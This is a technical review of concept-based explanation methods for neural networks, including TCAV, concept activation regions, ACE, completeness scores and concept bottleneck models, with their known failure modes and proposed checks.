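The main alternative to TCAV at the time was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. Kim and colleagues used the networks trained on captioned images to test whether people could get the same information from these maps.

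Fifty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of saliency map. Each person worked with one of two networks, one trained with 0% caption noise and the other with 100%. In each task, they saw four images with their saliency maps, then rated the importance of the image and of the caption on ten-point scales and their confidence on a five-point scale.

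The maps showed which of the two was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the participants either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led them to the correct answer, the other kind did not.

The study is good evidence that saliency maps can mislead people, at least about a whole network. It compared participants' interpretations of the maps with TCAV scores that the researchers computed. No participants saw those scores, so the study is only indirect evidence for TCAV and doesn't show that the scores would help people understand a network better. It also relies on the ground truth from the caption experiment, which is approximate.

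### The retinopathy model and the doctor

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The model assigns each retinal photograph a level from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). According to the slides, its accuracy was 85%. Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms or laser treatment scars, and the researchers used these signs as the concepts.

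At level 4, where the model was accurate, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that level and low for one that they do not. The scores matched medical practice less well at level 1, where HMA, a type of aneurysm, had a fairly high score although it is typical of a more severe level.

This mismatch fits the model's errors. The model often graded level 1 cases as level 2, where HMA is more common. When the doctor advising the team saw the result, she said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

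This example illustrates well how an expert might use TCAV, but it is weaker as a test of the method. Kim and colleagues treated agreement with the doctor as confirmation at level 4 and disagreement as a useful discovery at level 1, so almost any pattern of scores could have counted in TCAV's favour. The link between HMA and the grading errors is more informative, since the errors were known independently of TCAV. Confirming that link would require reducing the model's reliance on HMA and checking whether the errors became less frequent, which Kim and colleagues did not try.

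### Why the user chooses the concepts

Kim and colleagues presented the freedom to choose concepts as TCAV's main advantage. A saliency map can only highlight pixels, so a user can't use one to ask whether gender affects the class "doctor". A single filter may not match any concept the user has in mind. With TCAV, the user can test any concept that a set of examples can illustrate, even one the network's designers never thought of, without retraining the network.

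In the Quanta interview, Kim said that medical experts already had a list of concepts they cared about and didn't want a computer to supply one. A doctor who treats retinopathy was excited about TCAV because she had many hypotheses about the model and could now test them. Users can also test concepts that should not matter. If a cancer classifier had a high score for a bluish tint in its images, its users would have found a flaw.

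TCAV can only test concepts that examples can show, and Kim mentioned "love" as one that is very hard to express in images. It also misses any concept that nobody thinks to test. If a model relied on a mark left by one clinic's camera, a doctor could test a whole list of medical signs without discovering this. Kim's group was already working on a version that would discover concepts automatically, but she regarded human involvement as central to interpretability.

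## Do concept activation vectors in image models pass independent checks?

Concept activation vectors pass the easier independent checks but fail several harder ones. They usually detect their concept in new images, but they often respond to related concepts too. A high TCAV score also doesn't show that the network relies on the concept. Most researchers who found these problems want to repair the method rather than abandon it.

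### Whether layers agree

A TCAV user has to pick a layer, so it matters whether vectors from different layers agree. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if they have the same effect on the network. Let f be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, u the earlier layer's vector for "striped" and v the later layer's. The vectors are consistent if, for every activation a of the earlier layer,

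f(a + u) = f(a) + v

In other words, adding u early must have the same result as adding v late. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with every step of u. A purely linear f qualifies because the repeating part can be a constant.

Real networks don't fit this description, because they contain functions such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Suppose u adds 1 to a unit's value just before ReLU. The output rises by 1 if the value was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and not at all if it was −3, so no single v can match all three cases.

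This result is less damaging than it sounds because it concerns exact agreement for every activation, which is a strict standard for a nonlinear network. The practical concern is how often TCAV scores lead to different conclusions in different layers. Nicolson and colleagues measured this with a layer consistency score, |2(p − 0.5)|, where p is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. With eight layers, the consistency score is 1 if all of them agree, 0.5 if they split six to two, and 0 if they split evenly.

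They computed this score for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 16 concepts and 6 classes, and for a small network trained on Elements, their synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Cases with a score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Cases with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

If each of eight layers' results were a coin toss, the mean would be about 0.27, so real layers agree far more than chance. Still, in about one in seven ImageNet cases, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest.

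Layers can disagree even when their classifiers are accurate. The "striped" classifiers were more than 96% accurate in every ImageNet layer tested, yet stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards only near the end of the network. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that each layer's vector captures a different part of the concept. When they generated images to match the "car" vectors, early layers produced boxy shapes and later ones produced recognisable sections of cars. They recommend testing several layers, but users must still decide what to conclude when the layers disagree.

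### Vectors that respond to more than their label

Nicolson and colleagues also used the Elements dataset to test for entanglement, where a vector named for one concept responds to another. Each image contains four shapes, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". They trained one network on images in which colour and shape varied independently, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. For the striped triangles class, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers of the first network, but "red" also had a high score in the second.

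Triangles could still be any colour in the second dataset, and the network made no errors on the 2,374 of 5,000 test images that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red, and that "red" scores highly because its vector also points towards triangles.

The lack of errors shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle, but it may still treat red as extra evidence for a triangle. Every red shape in this dataset is a triangle, so that shortcut would never cause a mistake. Testing the network on red striped squares would help settle the question. The TCAV score wouldn't help, because it would be high in either case.

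Entanglement can also be negative. When the dataset had only three colours, the vectors for red, green and blue pointed partly away from each other, so the red vector also represented "not green and not blue". The effect was weaker with six colours, and Nicolson and colleagues doubt that such neat groupings will appear in natural photographs.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested for entanglement in photographs, using 148 object concepts from Broden and a ResNet-50. For "horse", the procedure was:

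1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images with and without horses.

The second probe's training data contained no horses. Probes trained this way still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

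Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that merely tend to accompany the concept. This may be too strong, because the second probe's training examples were selected using the first probe, which alone would make their vectors similar. Even a vector that represented only horses would produce false positives, and these would be the images with unusually high readings along it. But the experiment does show that high accuracy, which researchers commonly report, doesn't establish that a vector represents its concept.

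As a remedy, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend probes that respond to a concept the same way wherever it appears, and probes that match its location in the image. Both kinds produced vectors that fit their concepts better. They also propose judging vectors by their accuracy on hard examples, how well they mark the object's pixels, and whether they still work when the image is altered.

### Position in the image

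A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. When a user joins a convolutional layer's grids into one long vector, as Kim and colleagues did, the CAV has separate weights for each position. If the stripes in the concept set are mostly on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left".

Nicolson and colleagues deliberately made concept vectors that depended on position, and trained a network with classes that also depended on position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for the right-hand versions often didn't differ from chance. Users can therefore test with such vectors whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears in an image.

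To spot this problem in an ordinary CAV, they compute its length at each grid position. Where the length is near zero, that part of the image contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score. Single CAVs for "striped" had uneven lengths across the grid even when the concept set had no such bias, but the unevenness varied with the random images and averaged out over 30 CAVs.

### The skin-lesion case

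Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a medical task modelled on a published study of skin cancer diagnosis. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and made CAVs for clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as irregular streaks. They also made CAVs for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which shouldn't affect the diagnosis.

The classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random images, and 60–75% accurate when they were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. The classifiers for the three irrelevant features were 80–90% accurate, probably because those features are visually simpler.

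The better negative examples created a new problem. The vectors for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" should point away from each other, but their similarity was 0.11, while the "regular" vector's similarity to every other concept was zero or negative. Nicolson and colleagues suggest this happened because both concepts used the same negative examples. If so, each vector may mostly represent the presence of vascular structures, whether regular or not.

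The TCAV scores did not show this. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could give meaningful scores. Poor vectors can evidently produce plausible scores, which also weakens the retinopathy study by Kim and colleagues, because it relied heavily on agreement with medical knowledge.

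The ruler vectors were accurate, but their results were inconclusive. A ruler appeared to make a melanoma prediction more likely at one layer and less likely at another, although the accuracy of the two classifiers differed by less than 1%.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend making CAVs in several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping each vector's weight across the image. They stress that their findings are not a reason to stop using CAVs. These checks take little effort and can expose a bad vector, but a vector that passes them may still represent something other than its label.

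### Noise from the random images

Some of a CAV's variation comes only from the choice of random images. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the vector's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. This is easiest to understand for a difference of means, because the average of the concept images stays fixed and the variance of an average of N random activations is the variance of one activation divided by N. Wenkmann and Garreau proved the same rate for classifiers under mild assumptions, and the variance of each image's slope also falls at this rate.

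The variance of the TCAV score often levels off instead, because slopes near zero keep changing sign. The table shows how often a slope has the wrong sign if its noise has a standard deviation of 2/√N.

| Slope without noise | Wrong sign, N = 10 | Wrong sign, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 49% | 47% |

If the slope without noise is exactly zero, the sign remains a coin toss however many random images the user adds.

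These errors may not cancel out within a run, because all the images share one CAV and their signs can flip together. If 10 of 100 zebra images flip together, the score might jump between 0.7 and 0.8 from run to run, a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging over runs helps because each run uses different random images, so the errors are independent between runs. The variance of the average is then the variance of one run divided by the number of runs, so 25 runs would reduce the standard deviation to 0.01.

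This noise seems to be a modest problem for image models. In Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curve for one ResNet-50 layer, the variance of a single run's TCAV score levelled off at about 0.0013, a standard deviation of 0.04. In one layer of a text classifier, the standard deviation levelled off at 0.15, which is enough to reverse a verdict.

The 1/N rule for the vectors is also only approximate. In the same ResNet-50 layer, the fitted variance was 7.71/N + 0.10 for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and 7.24/N + 0.01 for the difference of means. It was 3.01/N + 0.49 for the default classifier type in the original TCAV software, so going from 10 to 300 random images reduces the variance only from 0.79 to 0.50. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with many random images for anyone who needs a stable vector rather than a stable score.

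More random images make a vector more repeatable, but they can't remove a bias in the concept images.

### Correlation and causation

TCAV measures the effect of moving an activation, but users often want to know what would happen if the concept were missing from the picture. Been Kim, TCAV's lead author, co-wrote *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, which addresses this question directly. It defines the causal concept effect as

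CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and E is the average over images. do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image without changing anything else, and do(C = 0) means removing it.

Comparing images with and without the concept can give a different answer from editing the concept out of an image. If most photographs of bicycles also show cars, the "bicycle" output will be higher for photographs with cars, even if editing out the cars would not change that output.

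Goyal, Kim and their co-authors tested TCAV on images whose colours they could edit exactly. Each image showed one red or green bar, and the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Changing a bar's colour did not change the network's answer, so the causal effect of colour was zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

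They repeated the test with other colour ratios, and with an object pasted into photographs of bathrooms and showers. The last column of the table shows estimates from a generative model, which they propose as a remedy.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | TCAV score | Generator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
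| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Rooms | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

The causal effect is a change in the classifier's output, while the TCAV score is a share of images, so a TCAV score of 0.96 next to an effect of 0.47 isn't necessarily a mistake. TCAV clearly fails in the cases where the true effect is zero.

The researchers think that the correlation between colour and class probably caused TCAV's error. If most of the red examples were horizontal, the "red" vector would point partly towards "horizontal". The sign rule may also have contributed, since it doesn't account for how small the slopes are. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but in either case a user would have wrongly concluded that colour mattered.

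The remedy uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to draw images from labels. The researchers have it draw the same image with and without the concept, and average the difference in the classifier's output. The estimates were close to the true effects, but the method has drawbacks:

- It needs concept labels for the images that train the generator, while TCAV needs only a small concept set.
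- The generator learns from the same correlated images, so it may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle.
- A version that starts from real images was less accurate, with an estimate of 0.30 for the bars where the true effect was 0.58.

Simple bars and pasted objects are also fairly easy to draw. Natural photographs usually have no exact answer to compare the estimates with.

### Fragility

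In *Adversarial TCAV* (2020), Soni, Shah and colleagues measured how much a CAV's usefulness depends on the random seed, which determines the negative examples. They trained CAVs for "tail" in VGG16, a convolutional classifier, and used them to retrieve pictures of cats. Across 50 seeds, the share of cat pictures retrieved ranged from 18% to 86%.

The proposed remedy changes each example slightly to make the network more confident about the example's class, which moves the two groups of activations apart, and then averages several classifiers. This raised the average share retrieved from 52% to 81% and cut the standard deviation from 21 to 6 percentage points.

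The results are more stable, but the vector may not represent "tail" any better. A vector that represented "cat" would do very well on this test. If the network recognises cats in the tail pictures, making it more confident about them could push the vector towards "cat".

Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, found that deliberate, subtle changes to the positive examples in a concept set can make an important concept appear irrelevant, or an irrelevant one important. They argue that a concept set needs the same protection as the model because people may reuse one small set in many analyses.

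Ordinary random noise had a smaller effect. When Brown and Kvinge added it to the striped images, the average slope for zebras fell from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer of an Inception model, but by 0.08 or less in the other three. They take this as evidence that concept methods are brittle even without an attacker. The evidence is moderate, since only one layer changed much. They also added noise only to the positive examples, so the classifier trained to find the concept vector could have learned to detect the noise. A similar problem could arise by accident if a user's concept images came from a worse camera than the random images.

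Kim and colleagues had earlier altered the images under test instead of the concept set. They changed other pictures slightly so that the network classified them as zebras, and found that the TCAV results for "striped" still differed in distribution from those for real zebras. They suggested using this difference as a warning of tampering.

### Concepts that a straight boundary can't separate

All of these checks assume that a concept is a direction, but a network can represent a concept clearly without giving it a direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with zebras, tigers, lions and cows. To classify well, the last layers of a network have to separate the four animals from each other, but they don't have to separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

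Suppose a layer has two units and places zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no line can separate zebras and tigers from lions and cows. Both of these groups average (0, 0), so the difference of their means is the zero vector, which gives no direction.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the concept activation vector with a region of activation space. Their classifier labels a new activation by how close it is to the positive and negative examples, so the region for "striped" can consist of separate clusters. The TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region.

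They compared both scores with the share of each class that shows the concept according to human labels. The correlations were:

- for handwritten digits, 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV
- for heartbeat recordings, 0.99 and 0.74
- for bird photographs, 0.86 and 0.52

Some of TCAV's errors were obvious, such as a link between American crows and yellow wings.

The region classifiers were also considerably more accurate on new examples than the linear ones, which is good evidence that some concepts don't fit a single direction. The correlations are weaker evidence against TCAV, because a score does better on them when it reflects what the images contain, while TCAV is meant to measure what affects the output. In the coloured-bar experiment, an accurate region for "red" would give horizontal bars a TCAR score of about 0.9, even though the network ignored colour. The comparison also used the layer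 just before the output, where Nicolson and colleagues advise against using TCAV because of the sign rule.

### Which claims survive

Readability is the best supported of the four claims someone might make about a concept vector. Linear classifiers detect many colours, textures and objects in new images with over 90% accuracy. They were much less accurate on the clinical skin concepts, and some concepts need a curved boundary.

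A concept activation vector does not always represent only the concept in its label. It can also pick up related concepts, positions in the image and features of the negative examples, so anyone who relies on a vector's label has to test that particular vector.

Independent checks support only a weak form of the claim that the network uses the concept. A significant TCAV score is evidence that something in the vector affects the output, but the score can be 1.0 for a concept that the network ignores. Editing the concept in the image and checking whether the output changes gives much stronger evidence.

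These studies leave steering largely untested. TCAV calculates the effect of an infinitely small step, and to compare layers, Nicolson and colleagues typically used steps of about 1% of an activation's usual length. Neither method shows whether adding a larger amount of the "striped" vector would make an image network respond as if it had seen stripes.

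## What goes wrong when the user chooses the concepts and the examples?

Two people who study the same network with different example images can get very different explanations, even if both sets of images define the concept well. They can also miss the concept that matters most, because a test only covers concepts that someone thought to include. The main evidence on the choice of images comes from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which kept the network fixed and changed the images used to explain it.

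### One network, two image collections

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both are parts of Broden, the dataset used in Network Dissection.

The first test used a simple linear model that predicts the network's output from an image's concept labels. For hockey arenas, the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For corn fields, "dog" was a top concept with Pascal but not with ADE20k. The contents of the two collections partly explain these differences. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, with little of the room visible.

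Next they used Network Dissection to label single units near the end of the network. Of the 123 units that got a label from both collections, 60 got very different labels according to the main text, and 69 according to the full list in the appendix. Unit 239, for example, was a "pool table" unit in ADE20k and a "horse" unit in Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 passed the usual threshold for both labels, but this is weak evidence that the others don't respond to both things, because a label can't score well in a collection that rarely shows the object.

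Finally, they trained CAVs for the same 32 concepts on each collection. They measured how well each vector worked by its AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. The vectors worked well, with an average AUC of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087. (The main text gives 0.078, which is the median of the 32 values.) The similarities ranged from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling".

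The CAV comparison is the most convincing of the three, because both collections had the same concepts. The paired vectors are far from interchangeable, but they have something in common. Of the 32 similarities, 29 were positive, and two random directions in a layer of 512 units would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

### How two nearly perpendicular vectors can both classify well

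Suppose a layer has two units and the network adds (1, 1) to the activation whenever an image shows a dog. The first unit also responds to furniture, and the second also responds to grass.

- In a collection of indoor photographs, furniture makes the first unit unreliable, so a classifier for "dog" relies on the second and finds a vector close to (0, 1).
- In a collection of outdoor photographs, grass makes the second unit unreliable, so the classifier finds a vector close to (1, 0).

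Each vector is accurate on its own collection, and the two vectors are at right angles, even though the network represents dogs identically in both collections.

The difference can reverse a TCAV result. If the gradient of a class score is (1, −1), the slope is 1 along the outdoor vector and −1 along the indoor one. A step of (1, 1), which is what a dog really adds, wouldn't change the score. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not the TCAV scores, so their study doesn't show how often this happens.

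Too few examples can also produce different vectors. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used a layer with far more units than their 100 training images per probe, and every concept was perfectly separable in the training data. Many boundaries then fit the examples equally well, and which one is found depends on the training algorithm. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences in the two-collection study, where ADE20k supplied about 11,800 training images for 512 units.

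Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing images that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each image collection to copy the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the original network's behaviour an explanation based on each collection can capture. Pascal's figure may be lower partly because it had only about 6,000 training images for 365 scenes.

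### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Anyone who says that a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets and showers seems to assume that it can recognise toilets and showers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet-18. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images above the rest, adjusted for how common each concept or class was. The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts but 37.5% for the scene classes. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for the species classes.

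They also compared ten scenes with the five concepts that an existing explanation method ranked as most important for each. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. Bathroom scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). They conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easier to learn than the class.

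This conclusion is too strong, because a network can combine several weak signs into a reliable one. If five independent signs are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms by their fixtures and still recognise bathrooms more accurately than it recognises any single fixture. The comparison also favours the scene classes, because the network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier, in some cases trained on little more than ten positive images.

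The result is more damaging when a concept is barely readable. "Sculpture" was one of the top concepts for art galleries, but it scored only 0.7%, when random guessing would score about 0.3%. The network seems unlikely to rely on a concept that a classifier can hardly find in its features, though the classifier may have had too few examples. For toilets, the gap between 39.9% and 43.3% is too small to be conclusive, and editing the toilet out of the picture would be a better test.

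### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recruited 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether people can use such explanations. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, the interface turned the ticks into scores for four scenes, and the participants guessed which scene the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

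| Explanation | Share of concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the concept groups, the last column treats the highest-scoring scene as the participant's prediction. The researchers used only images for which ticking the correct concepts would give the right answer, so all the errors came from people misjudging which concepts were present.

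The concept explanations had at most a small advantage over the examples. The group given 8 concepts and the group given examples differed by 4.8 points, but individual results varied widely and each group had 25 people, so the standard error of that difference is nearly 8 points. The data are therefore consistent with no advantage.

The proposed limit of 32 concepts is based mainly on participants' preferences. When they could trade simplicity against correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Participants got gradually worse at recognizing concepts as the number grew, with no sudden drop at 32. The limit is a rough guide, but many methods far exceed it, such as Network Dissection, which uses more than a thousand concepts.

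### The concept nobody thought to test

To find concepts that users overlook, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, had a program collect them. Their method, ACE, has four steps:

1. Take 50 images of a class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full image, run it through the network and record its activation.
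3. Group similar activations into 25 clusters, keep the 40 segments closest to the centre of each, and discard clusters that come from only a few images.
4. Treat each remaining cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score.

ACE found concepts that a user might not have tested. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images and found jerseys in 48 of them.

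People also found the clusters coherent. When 30 participants picked the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled. They agreed less about what the concepts were, with an average of 56% describing a cluster with the most common word or a synonym. In a separate test, removing the five most important concepts from images made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had got right. This is good evidence that the concepts matter, because it doesn't depend on the TCAV score, although cutting pieces out of a photograph also makes it look unnatural.

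With ACE, someone still has to choose the layer, the segment sizes and the number of clusters, and then name the clusters. They also have to decide whether clusters for wavy, calm and shiny water are three concepts or one. ACE can find only concepts that correspond to a patch of the image, so it would probably miss something like the number of people in a scene.

### Measuring whether the list is complete

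Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) note in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that even ten concepts with high TCAV scores can leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained, and that concepts suggested by people may encode confirmation bias.

Their completeness score measures how much of the network's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance)

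A_concepts is the original network's accuracy when one layer's activation is rebuilt from the concepts alone. A small network is trained to rebuild the activation from measurements of how strongly each concept is present in the input, and the rest of the original network then runs on the result. If the original network is 90% accurate, guessing is 10% accurate and the concepts alone give 70%, the completeness is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75.

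The score applies to a set of concepts because concepts can matter jointly. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present in half of the inputs. Knowing whether one concept is present doesn't help predict the output, so either concept alone has a completeness of 0, while the pair has a completeness of 1. TCAV could easily miss both concepts, because adding either one raises the output for half the inputs and lowers it for the other half.

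Yeh and colleagues also built a discovery method that searches for a complete set of concepts. On artificial images where five of fifteen shapes determined the labels, participants identified all five shapes from its results, compared with an average of three from ACE's results.

High completeness doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, though. For a classifier of film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Two covered negative phrases, with frequent words such as "worst" and "awful", and the other two covered mostly positive phrases. These concepts nearly repeat the labels that the classifier predicts. Users still have to choose the layer and the number of concepts, and work out what each concept means.

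Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, have since proved a bound on the error in a network's outputs when a layer's activations are rebuilt from the concepts. The output error is at most L times the rebuilding error, where L is the most the output can change per unit of change in the activation. With L = 3 and a rebuilding error of 0.1, the output error is at most 0.3. The bound holds whether or not anyone can name the concepts, so people still have to interpret them.

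### Networks that have to use the user's concepts

Another approach builds the network around the user's list from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks with two parts. The first predicts a list of concepts from the input, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs, and the second predicts the outcome, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. A doctor can then correct a mistaken concept and see how the prediction changes.

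This should guarantee that the network uses the named concepts, but only if each concept's unit carries no other information. Researchers call it leakage when a unit carries extra information that helps with the prediction.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by cutting the list to one concept. They used knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts. Predicting severity from the true value of a single concept gave an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. When they trained both parts of the network together, a single concept unit gave an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they got with all ten. The unit evidently carried much more information than its concept. Training the two parts separately brought the errors back near those for the true concepts, so they suggest that separate training may be the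 only version that works as intended.

Separate training doesn't always prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", in handwritten digits. They then used its outputs to predict whether digits were odd or even in data that contained no 4s or 5s. The two concepts should have been useless for this task, giving an accuracy of 50%, but the accuracy was 69%.

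The leak occurs because the network outputs a probability that depends on how close the image is to the boundary, rather than a plain yes or no. An image of a 9 might get 0.10 for "is a 4" and an image of a 0 might get 0.01, and the second part of the network can use the difference. A projection onto a CAV is also a graded number, so it can carry extra information in the same way.

Leakage can also hide that a concept is missing from the list. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the list contained only two of them. If exactly one of those two is present, the answer depends entirely on the third, so a classifier given only the true labels for the two listed concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained network reached 0.999 because the units for the two listed concepts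 also carried information about the missing one. A user who looked at that score would have concluded that the list was complete.

### Random words as concepts

Recent work suggests that the user's list of concepts sometimes makes no difference. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that use one linear step to map image features to concepts and another to map concepts to classes. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts, the network can do the same calculation whatever the concepts are called. Such networks were over 85% accurate on 100 kinds of object when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

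Tapli and colleagues recommend adding a nonlinear step before the concepts and always comparing a relevant concept list with an irrelevant one. The comparison is useful and easy to run. The nonlinear step makes the choice of list matter more, but it can't rule out leakage, since the digit network had nonlinear layers too.

The labelling process can cause the same problem. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a bird classifier whose concepts had all been replaced by meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza". It could still identify species correctly from one or two of these phrases. Each phrase was assigned to particular species, and the labelling program looked for it only in pictures of those species, so the concept labels revealed the species.

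Researchers disagree about whether to remove leakage, the information a unit carries beyond its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty during training that pushes each unit to drop this extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a network without leakage has to be inaccurate. With only 22 bird concepts, a network that avoided leakage was 47.6% accurate. A network with 500 extra unnamed units was 73.3% accurate, predicted the concepts about equally well, and still responded properly when users corrected those predictions, provided its training had included such corrections.

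This is a strong case for allowing leakage when accuracy matters. But most of the 26-point gain presumably comes from information that nobody has named, so a user who wants to know what the network relies on still can't see it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but argues that they are still useful.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) classify images from free-form text instead of a fixed list of concepts. The user no longer has to choose the concepts, but the classifier then depends on what the text mentions.

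### The criticisms as tests

The following criticisms apply to any model in which someone chooses the concepts and the examples, and each one comes with a test.

1. **The vector depends on the examples.** Collect two separate sets of examples for the same concept and train a vector on each. Check whether the vectors point in similar directions and lead to the same conclusions.
2. **The vector works only on inputs like its examples.** Test it on inputs from a different source, especially the kind the model will meet in use.
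3. **The vector picks up things that accompany the concept.** Test it on inputs that have the concept without its usual companions, and on inputs that have the companions without the concept.
4. **The model barely represents the concept.** Measure how well a simple classifier can read the concept from the model's activations, given plenty of examples, and compare the result with chance.
5. **An important concept is missing.** Measure how much of the model's behaviour the chosen concepts can reproduce on their own.
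6. **The concept's reading carries other information.** Replace the graded readings with the true yes-or-no labels and see how much accuracy disappears.
7. **Meaningless concepts would do just as well.** Repeat the analysis with random or irrelevant concepts and compare the results.
8. **The explanation doesn't help people.** Check whether people who see it predict the model's behaviour better than people who see only examples of that behaviour.

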